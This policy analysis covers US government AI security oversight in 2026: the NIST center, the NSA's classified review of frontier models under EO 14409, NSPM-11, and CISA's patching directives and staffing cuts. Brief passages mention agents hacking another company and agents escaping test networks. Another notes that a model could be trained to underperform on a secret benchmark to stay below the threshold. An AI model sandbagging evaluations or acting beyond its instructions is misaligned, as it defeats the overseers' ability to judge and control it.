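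There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of which model is best at breaking into banks would help criminals choose one and could show a foreign government which model is most worth stealing. The case is weaker for results on Chinese models that anyone can already download and test.

The halt was only partial. ABC News wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes the July study of Kimi K3 and evaluations of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. The center also kept publishing guidance documents. The public no longer gets its findings on the newest American models, though it got few of those before June either. Under Biden, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of an unreleased model, but the later evaluations on NIST's list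 that name a developer are all about Chinese companies and use American models mainly for comparison.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers and developers, and that the center's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the center to work alongside the NSA and did not object to the classified tests.

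Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that the center's latest evaluations reportedly did not examine whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censor answers. The AI Action Plan had told the center to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether the center would test for propaganda in future, and what justified the reported ousting of two directors and the blocking of its reports. He requested answers by 1 September.

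### Reporting to the White House

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Two former officials told ABC News in November about an informal request for the center's officials to report to a White House office.

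Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, even about biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

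Events earlier in 2026 give the second group a fairly strong argument. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people the president listens to, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The center was removed from the White House, and its evidence seems to have had little influence. British experience also suggests that access helps. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than the American center, though neither has direct regulatory powers.

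The center was also already less independent than the critics' warnings imply. Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage it since about April, at Lutnick's invitation. Budd addressed his June letter to them and only sent Lutnick a copy. The White House had already removed one director and restricted publication while the center was formally under the Commerce Department alone.

The critics are still right to object to the combination of White House control and secrecy. When the same officials supervise the testers and decide what the public sees, outsiders cannot tell an honest favorable result from a softened one. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. If the center published its tests of American models as fully as its test of DeepSeek, outside researchers could repeat some of the work and notice if someone had changed a conclusion. Resuming publication,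 even with the dangerous details removed, would do more to answer the critics than moving the officials back to the Commerce Department.

### Working without a statute

No law creates the center or sets out its duties, so Lutnick could rename it and redirect its work in 2025 without asking Congress. The lack of a law also explains much of what happened in 2026. The White House could remove Burns in his first week because the director has no fixed term and no legal protection from dismissal. An instruction was enough to stop the center from reporting its findings because no law requires it to report them to the public or to Congress. Officials deciding on a model like Mythos are not legally required to consult the center, and companies that receive its findings are not required to act on them.

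The center has survived a change of president and two name changes, and Congress has continued to fund it. It has probably lasted partly because it is useful to companies. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support, and developers benefit from having one technical team in government that understands their products.

Members of Congress drafted bills in 2026 that would write the center into law. This would make the center harder to close and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. One of the bills, which went before a House committee, would also raise the center's funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that this bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Companies could still decline to submit a model or ignore its test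 results unless Congress also gave the center power over them.

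## The national security agencies and the classified review of new models

In EO 14409, Trump ordered a classified process to judge how well new AI models can hack. The NSA has the largest role in it, and NIST only advises.

### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of the order makes the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of Defense) and CISA (acting for the Department of Homeland Security) responsible for building the review. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave them 60 days, ending on 1 August 2026.

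They begin with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a set threshold is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, makes the decision. He also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force. Rudd must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and CISA's director, but he doesn't need their agreement. The order tells the agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

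Developers have no say in whether the NSA applies the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Koopman is right that the order provides no way to appeal. But the NSA can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model until someone gives it the model, so in practice the agency still depends on the developer.

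The rest of the process is formally voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order therefore puts the review before even a limited release, though news accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

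The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, a company that writes control software for water utilities could use the new model to find and fix flaws in its own code before criminals get a model that can find the same flaws. The order says that early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but it sets no conditions for becoming a partner.

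Section 3 ends with the ban on mandatory licensing, which reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The ban limits only section 3, so the government can still use any other law that lets it restrict a model, and the administration did so ten days after signing the order.

### The unpublished August framework

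On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline. The White House went through it with companies the next day but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

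Most of what is public about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model, meaning one that others cannot download, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit them as close to release as possible.

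Reviewing a nearly finished model gives the best guide to what the public will get, but by then the company's own staff may have been using it for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that an unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's agents hacking another company that summer. Section 3 lets developers submit a model while it is still under development, so the government could look for such dangers earlier. The August framework reportedly makes little use of this option.

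A month later, people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or exactly which models the review covered. One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

### Which developers take part

The government has not published a list of participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies at the 4 August meeting, and Nolan reports that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by 24 June, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them.

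Three weeks after the meeting, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking with the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could also mean using a model for the agency's own work rather than checking whether it is safe to release. The NSA was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of military networks.

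The strongest evidence that the reviews are real came in December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them. Two days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency did not deny in that statement that it reviews unreleased models.

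If VandeHei's account is right, the review is more than "assigned on paper", because somebody is doing the work and the results affect releases. But it has not yet been "shown to work", because nobody outside the process knows what the reviewers found in the rejected models or whether the developers had missed it.

### Whether the review is voluntary

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, but here they effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute.

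Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank regularly criticizes Trump, but others with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made much the same argument in June. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's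 policy.

They are largely right about the leading companies. A developer can legally refuse a review, but it would be risking a very valuable product if the administration lost patience. There is no public case of the government punishing a company simply for refusing, and the action against Anthropic came before the framework existed. Still, OpenAI's delay shows that a request can be enough to make a company wait.

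This makes the government better prepared than section 3 alone suggests. Officials who find a dangerous model can evidently hold it back within days. But companies are not assured the protections of an ordinary licensing system, which would let them read the standard, get written reasons for a refusal and challenge those reasons in court. The arrangement also depends on companies continuing to comply. If one refused and sued, a judge would have to decide how far export control law reaches, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

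A mandatory system would need much of what the agencies are now building. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point about the benchmark, which a future government could use to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA had an office for AI security well before the order. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 to bring together the agency's scattered AI security work. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* describes it as a focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Its original job was to help the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors adopt AI safely, and did not include judging whether a company's next product was too dangerous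 to release.

The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors and other companies. Its web page now calls it the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, in line with Trump's new terminology. The page defines the center's field as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That definition covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's network, so it is wider than the one in NSPM-11, which mostly leaves out agents that act outside their instructions.

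The NSA gives no staff number or budget for its AI Security Center. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the top models aggressively, and notes that tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters compound. But most of them have other jobs. Horizon, which places technical experts in government, reports in its guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the center's specialists also help the Commerce Department's center with evaluations. In May, Rudd announced a task force on running commercial AI models on the most secret military and intelligence networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that the task force's technical expertise will come mainly from the AI Security Center. The same experts may therefore have to help the military adopt models quickly and help decide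 whether to delay them.

### Security tasks in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 gave the center another large job, helping companies protect their models from theft. In April, the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Under the memorandum, the NSA can share intelligence about spies with willing companies, stage mock attacks on their systems, help vet their employees and advise on the security of data centers. Defense contractors already get similar technical support.

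The memorandum set a 120-day deadline, which fell on 3 October, for seven tasks. Three deal with purchasing, training and a reserve of outside experts. The table shows the other four and two related security tasks on different schedules.

| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 | What the public can expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnerships to protect companies' models | NSA's AI Security Center, for the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director | 3 October | Announcements, if the NSA or a company chooses to make them |
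| Strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary, NSA | 3 October | A document, after four White House officials review it |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary through the NSA, director of national intelligence | 3 October | Publication only "where appropriate" |
| Shared exchanges of data and models | Director of national intelligence, defense and energy secretaries, NSA | 3 October, to start | Little, since the exchanges serve classified work |
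| Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and budget director | 3 September | No duty to publish |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Director of national intelligence | None | Findings shared with allies "as appropriate" |

The table shows why these deadlines are hard to check. An agency could submit its test methods on time, but outsiders might not see them for months, or it could miss the date without anyone outside noticing. The partnerships are the easiest task to observe. In the statement Lotz quotes, the NSA said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend them. Lotz also links to a federal advisory from September about malicious distillation by Chinese AI companies. The statement and the advisory are evidence of activity, but they do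 not show whether it has prevented a theft.

A test range would give agencies a closed copy of real networks where they could observe an AI system over several days. This could reveal much more than a benchmark of separate tasks, particularly about agents. However, the memorandum calls only for a plan that includes a range, and it makes the range itself depend on funding from Congress.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government has recognized that it can't build the best models itself and needs the means to check the ones it buys. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy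 than the White House admits, and doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules on accountability.

### Energy Department laboratories and State Department diplomats

EO 14409 gives the Energy Department no task, though its laboratories have skills that the NSA lacks. The department has 17 national laboratories, and several have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. According to Horizon, these three have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. A team there could check whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance would work, which a hacking specialist could not do.

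The laboratories already contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, the testing group that the Commerce Department's center convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department as a member, along with the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. But *Building AI Surge Capacity* says the laboratories' AI teams are typically small and overextended, so a laboratory with thousands of scientists may have only a few who can test a frontier model.

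The State Department has a smaller role. Under NSPM-11, it is to write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI and sharing what the intelligence agencies learn. Some of the expertise would likely come from its new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which is in the part of the department that handles arms control and the spread of weapons. People with that background know how governments verify each other's promises and warn each other about accidents. That knowledge would help if an AI agent escaped across borders, or if Washington wanted to ask Beijing about an attack whose source was unclear. Little is public about the bureau's work on AI, and neither June document mentions it.

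### How many reviews the agencies might face

The government has not said how many models it expects to review, so the load has to be estimated. Assume that five developers each submit six models a year and that every review takes the full 30 days. That makes 30 reviews a year, and the average number under way at any time is

30 reviews × 30 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 2.5

If each review needed eight full-time testers, which is also an assumption, the government would need about 20 testers on average, but more in busy periods. If submissions arrived at random, five or more reviews would overlap about a tenth of the time, requiring at least 40 testers. Over about six weeks in June and July 2026, the government dealt with new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

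These numbers are manageable for an agency as large as the NSA if it can find enough people who understand both hacking and AI. They would grow quickly if the agency got the access to "all the models" that Kosiba wants. Shorter reviews would reduce the workload, but they would also make reviewers less likely to find a hidden weakness.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider checks either decision. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, no model would be tested for it, and the people best placed to notice the gap would be those who wrote the benchmark.

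The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These nonprofit or university-run organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The centers the federation names have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

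The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Without published criteria, a hospital network can't know whether it could qualify, and a rejected company can't tell whether officials treated it fairly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's. There is no sign that this has happened, but nothing in the public parts of the framework would prevent it.

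Both proposals are sensible, and the second would cost very little. The outside assessors would be free of pressure from the companies but not from the Defense Department, which pays them and includes the NSA. They would also take up part of a 30-day review. They could avoid this by auditing the benchmark once or twice a year and retesting a few models afterward, instead of joining every review.

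### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, or train it to do badly on them so that it stays below the threshold. A foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones the agency knows how to carry out.

Some findings also need protection, as the events behind VandeHei's article show. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. The work stayed secret for months. If the discovery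 had been announced in the summer, every intelligence service would have known what to look for before American organizations had started to upgrade their encryption.

The framework isn't classified, and none of this is a reason to hide it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House could publish the definition of a covered model, the steps of a review, the office to contact and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any test questions. Developers that weren't invited to the August meeting would benefit most, since they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, would also move the reviews to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

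### Models and dangers outside the review

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

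The exclusion of open-weight models changes little for Chinese models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exclusion is harder to defend for American models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it needs review before release more than a closed model does.

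The other gap is that the Section 3 benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons could fall below the threshold. The reported August definition refers to "national security risks" in general, which might let officials consider such a model anyway, but the framework doesn't define the phrase, so outsiders can't be sure. A hacking score can also suggest whether an agent would be able to break out of a test network, but it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to go outside its instructions and try.

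The Commerce Department's center tests models for some of these other dangers, but the order doesn't tie the results to the "covered frontier model" label. Horizon notes that the present arrangements focus mainly on hacking because that is where models like Mythos improved sharply. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, expects a similar improvement in biology soon, though many experts are skeptical. In mid-2025 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could test whether AI can help make such weapons. Neither of the published June documents assigns that testing to any of them.

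## Defending civilian agencies and critical infrastructure

The classified reviews can at best delay a dangerous model. Attackers will eventually have something as good, and then a lot will depend on how well ordinary government offices, hospitals and water utilities secure their own computers. CISA is the main federal agency responsible for helping them. It can give orders to civilian agencies but can only offer advice and services to private companies.

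### Orders for agencies, advice for companies

CISA's strongest power is the binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to civilian federal agencies about protecting their computer systems, such as an order to fix an email server by a set date. A statute gives this power to the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes CISA, and requires agencies to comply. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the military and the intelligence agencies run, so CISA can't use one to order fixes to a classified Air Force network.

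CISA has no comparable power over the companies that own much of the country's critical infrastructure. It leads voluntary partnerships in 16 sectors, such as energy and water, though in some it hands the lead to another department, known as the sector risk management agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* points out that the results often depend on whether owners are willing and able to take part, pay for better protection and report incidents quickly. For example, a small water utility with one computer technician may not have time to follow CISA's advice, even if it agrees with all of it.

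### Three days to fix the worst flaws

Section 2(c) of EO 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would "expedite and prioritize" the cyber defense of civilian agencies, according to Minto's *The 30-Day Clock*. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the order. MeriTalk reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had announced the directive on 3 June and called it one of several responses to the order. CISA had already discussed the directive's new time limits with a few agencies, so some of the work may have begun before the order.

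The directive is about patching, or installing updates that fix known software flaws. When a company releases a patch, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, then break into machines that don't have it yet. AI can make this much faster. AI also helps researchers find more flaws, and Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse, was set up to coordinate the repairs. Agencies can't install every patch at once, so they need to know which ones are most urgent.

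CISA ranks each security flaw by four criteria: whether the affected machine can be reached from the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of those that attackers are known to have used, whether an attacker could automate every step of the break-in, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control of the machine. CISA publishes the last three for each catalogued flaw, but agencies must work out for themselves which of their machines are reachable from the internet.

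If a flaw meets all four criteria, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws get more time. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws had to be fixed within three days, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

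Agencies had to update their patching policies immediately and their procedures for common flaws within 60 days, by 9 August. They have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new time limits. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, gave cloud companies the same deadline to adopt matching rules. It is therefore too early to judge how well the directive works. But CISA has already set similarly short deadlines in particular emergencies. On 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an order giving agencies two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

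Experts disagree about whether three days is realistic. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told the military communications and electronics association AFCEA that agencies would manage it, and that CISA had avoided a 24-hour limit to keep the deadline achievable. CISA can also help agencies check for break-ins. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

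The general record supports Beardsley's view. CISA itself cited figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Those figures cover many kinds of organizations, and federal agencies may do better because they have orders to follow.

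### Agencies that miss the deadlines

An earlier directive shows more directly how agencies respond to CISA's orders. In December 2024, CISA told them to adopt secure settings for their cloud services by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the mandatory settings in place by the deadline. In February 2026, 78 still had not (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

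An agency that missed a single setting counts as a failure, so the 78 agencies were not necessarily wide open to attack. But some of the missing settings were basic, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a block on outdated ways of logging in. A criminal can exploit either gap without an advanced AI model.

The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives, which agencies are legally required to follow. According to SecurityWeek, the 2021 directive behind the catalog required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalize those that fell behind. If the new three-day limit works the same way, an overstretched agency can miss it with little penalty, but attackers will have longer to get in.

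CISA is responsible for some of the delays too. Since 2012 it has run a program that gives agencies tools to monitor their networks. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, reported that some agencies had not fully adopted the program because they lacked guidance. CISA also had not told the sector agencies how to work with others on protecting operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

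Operational technology (OT) became a more pressing problem in the summer of 2026, when hackers targeted it in attacks on the water sector. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that federal agencies had not taken the steps required for their own OT. A coalition is urging CISA to issue a directive on it. A directive would help with federal buildings and dams, but city water companies would not have to follow it.

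### Staff, money and leadership

CISA has far fewer people to do this work than it did at the start of 2025. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reported that roughly 1,000 had left by June of that year. Official figures broadly support the title's "nearly one-third". The departures equal 30 percent of the 3,292 employees in the administration's budget documents, or 27 percent of the 3,732 jobs that CISA had money to fill.

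The table compares the official figures reported by Defense One (2025), Federal News Network (2025) and AFCEA. The 2026 job and employee numbers are derived from the cuts the administration requested for 2027.

| | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | 2026, according to the 2027 request | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funded jobs | 3,732 | 2,649 | 3,732 | 2,865 |
| Full-time employees or equivalent | 3,292 | 2,324 | 3,294 | 2,528 |

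CISA's official budget totals hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, even though about 1,000 people had left the agency. It appears that the deep cut the administration requested for 2026 never took effect in the budget, while the departures left many funded jobs empty. The budget is therefore a poor guide to how many people work at CISA.

Mullin's statements in June 2026 give a better idea of the size of CISA's workforce. He promised to refill about 600 jobs, and Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* gives his target as 2,800 employees, which implies that CISA had around 2,200 at the time. Mullin also said that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be", which is hard to reconcile with his target, since 2,200 is nearly four-fifths of 2,800. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were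 waiting for security clearances by September.

The administration could hire these people and still cut 867 funded jobs in 2027, because so many jobs are vacant. CISA would then be larger than in mid-2026 but much smaller than at the start of 2025.

Press reports put the proposed 2027 cut to CISA's budget at anywhere from about $360 million to $707 million. The largest figure is the value of the programs that would shrink or end. The smaller figures account for work and money that would move to CISA from elsewhere. According to AFCEA, CISA's total budget would fall by more than $385 million to $2.49 billion if Congress approved the proposal.

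Under the request, CISA would stop its work on election security and chemical plant safety, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would also have fewer security advisers around the country and much less money for training infrastructure operators. The division that manages CISA's partnerships with companies, states and foreign governments would lose 120 of its 145 jobs, according to MeriTalk.

CISA has also lacked a permanent leader during this period. In June, Mullin said a nominee for director would go to the Senate, but Andersen was still acting director in November. CISA has no seat on the Super Intelligence Force either.

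### How well agencies understand the risks from AI

Biden's 2023 executive order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power stations, to assess which AI attacks were likely and how much damage they would do. The first assessments were due by 29 January 2024, with new ones every year after that. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked the first 17 assessments, submitted by nine agencies, for six steps that a useful risk assessment should include.

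| Step | Assessments that fully covered it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Agencies were good at describing AI and listing precautions but had not worked out which dangers mattered most. Only one assessment considered how likely the risks it described were. Suppose an assessment of water systems warns that criminals could use AI to write convincing emails to plant staff, and that a faulty AI system could add too much chlorine. Without estimates of likelihood and harm, nobody can tell which problem to spend money on first.

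GAO accepted that 90 days was short and put much of the blame on the department's instructions, which didn't require everything the assessments needed. The instructions did categorize the risks well. In December 2023 CISA sorted AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and design failures that cause malfunctions or "unintended behavior". These categories are close to the three kinds of threat the government faces in 2026 and broader than the definitions in Trump's June memorandum.

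The department improved its template in August 2024 but still left out likelihood. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the remaining gaps and planned new guidance that November. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the second round was due. In March he ordered a review of federal preparedness policy, and the department paused the 2024 memorandum that governs its work on critical infrastructure.

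The recommendation was still open in July 2026. The department told GAO that nobody could develop sector risk assessments until the review was over, and it now expects to finish on 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act "expeditiously". GAO's only detailed look at these assessments therefore covers a round that agencies completed more than two years before Anthropic released Mythos. The government has gone backward on this task, because in 2024 agencies at least had an order to assess the risks of AI every year.

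Inspectors general have mostly looked at how agencies use AI themselves. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) describes a review that praised the Department of Homeland Security for appointing a chief AI officer and listing its AI systems, but found 20 areas in which it needed to improve. The main concern was that the department's own AI might infringe people's rights or endanger their safety, so fixing all 20 would not necessarily help it understand how criminals might use AI against a hospital.

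### The breaches of November 2026

A series of break-ins that came to light in November 2026 is a rough test of the government's basic defenses. They affected the FBI, the Agriculture Department, a Treasury bureau, the Air Force, and an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The Air Force breach is the most worrying of those with public details. Intruders got into Cloud One, a computing platform that hosts applications for command and control, logistics and personnel records. They reached its control plane, which administrators use to manage the rest of the platform. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) cites press reports that the intruders got in earlier in the year and that the Air Force noticed only during a recent upgrade. The intruders did not compromise any classified or mission-critical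 systems. It remains unclear who they were and what information they took.

Two experts told DefenseScoop that the hackers probably didn't need AI. One of them, former Air Force chief software officer Nicolas Chaillan, said the Air Force should be able to detect such an intrusion "in minutes, let alone days". Chaillan isn't a neutral judge, because he has long criticized the service for not following his plans for defending Cloud One. But a delay of months is still a serious failure, and AI agents that can move through a network quickly would make such a delay more damaging.

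An unauthorized user got into part of the systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which tracks money laundering, and the bureau took some of its systems offline. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) mentions the breach alongside the worldwide growth in AI-powered attacks, but gives no evidence that the intruder used AI. At a House hearing on 1 December, four financial regulators assured lawmakers that they were being vigilant, a claim that is hard to check.

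The system shared by the CIA and the director of national intelligence handled open-source intelligence, which comes from public sources. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). There is no public indication that AI was used in that hack. FedScoop also mentions the FBI breach but does not attribute it to AI. It is hard to conclude much from the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches without knowing what the intruders reached.

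None of these accounts establishes that AI was responsible, which suggests that hackers can get into important federal systems by ordinary means. Better AI would let more people break in more often.

The breaches are weaker evidence about CISA. The Air Force and the intelligence agencies are mainly responsible for defending their own systems. The Treasury and the Agriculture Department must follow CISA's directives, but a break-in at either could have happened even with CISA at full strength. To blame the cuts, one would need to know that CISA failed to give a warning or help that it would have given before them.

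### Whether the cuts have weakened the country's defenses

The administration says it is returning CISA to its core mission. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026), the proposed cuts for 2027 are aimed at election security, misinformation and external engagement. An agency can stop countering misinformation without weakening its protection of power stations. Geller (2026) obtained a November memo from Andersen and describes it in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. The memo also has a sensible focus, directing CISA's leaders to study how critical services depend on one another, since a failure at one power company could stop the water pumps and hospitals it supplies.

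CISA also had waste to cut. Between 2020 and 2024 it received more than $138 million for bonuses to keep employees with rare cybersecurity skills. It paid some of the bonuses to people without those skills and kept poor records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). Some of CISA's worst problems have little to do with its size. For example, more staff would not have given it the power to make 78 agencies change their cloud settings.

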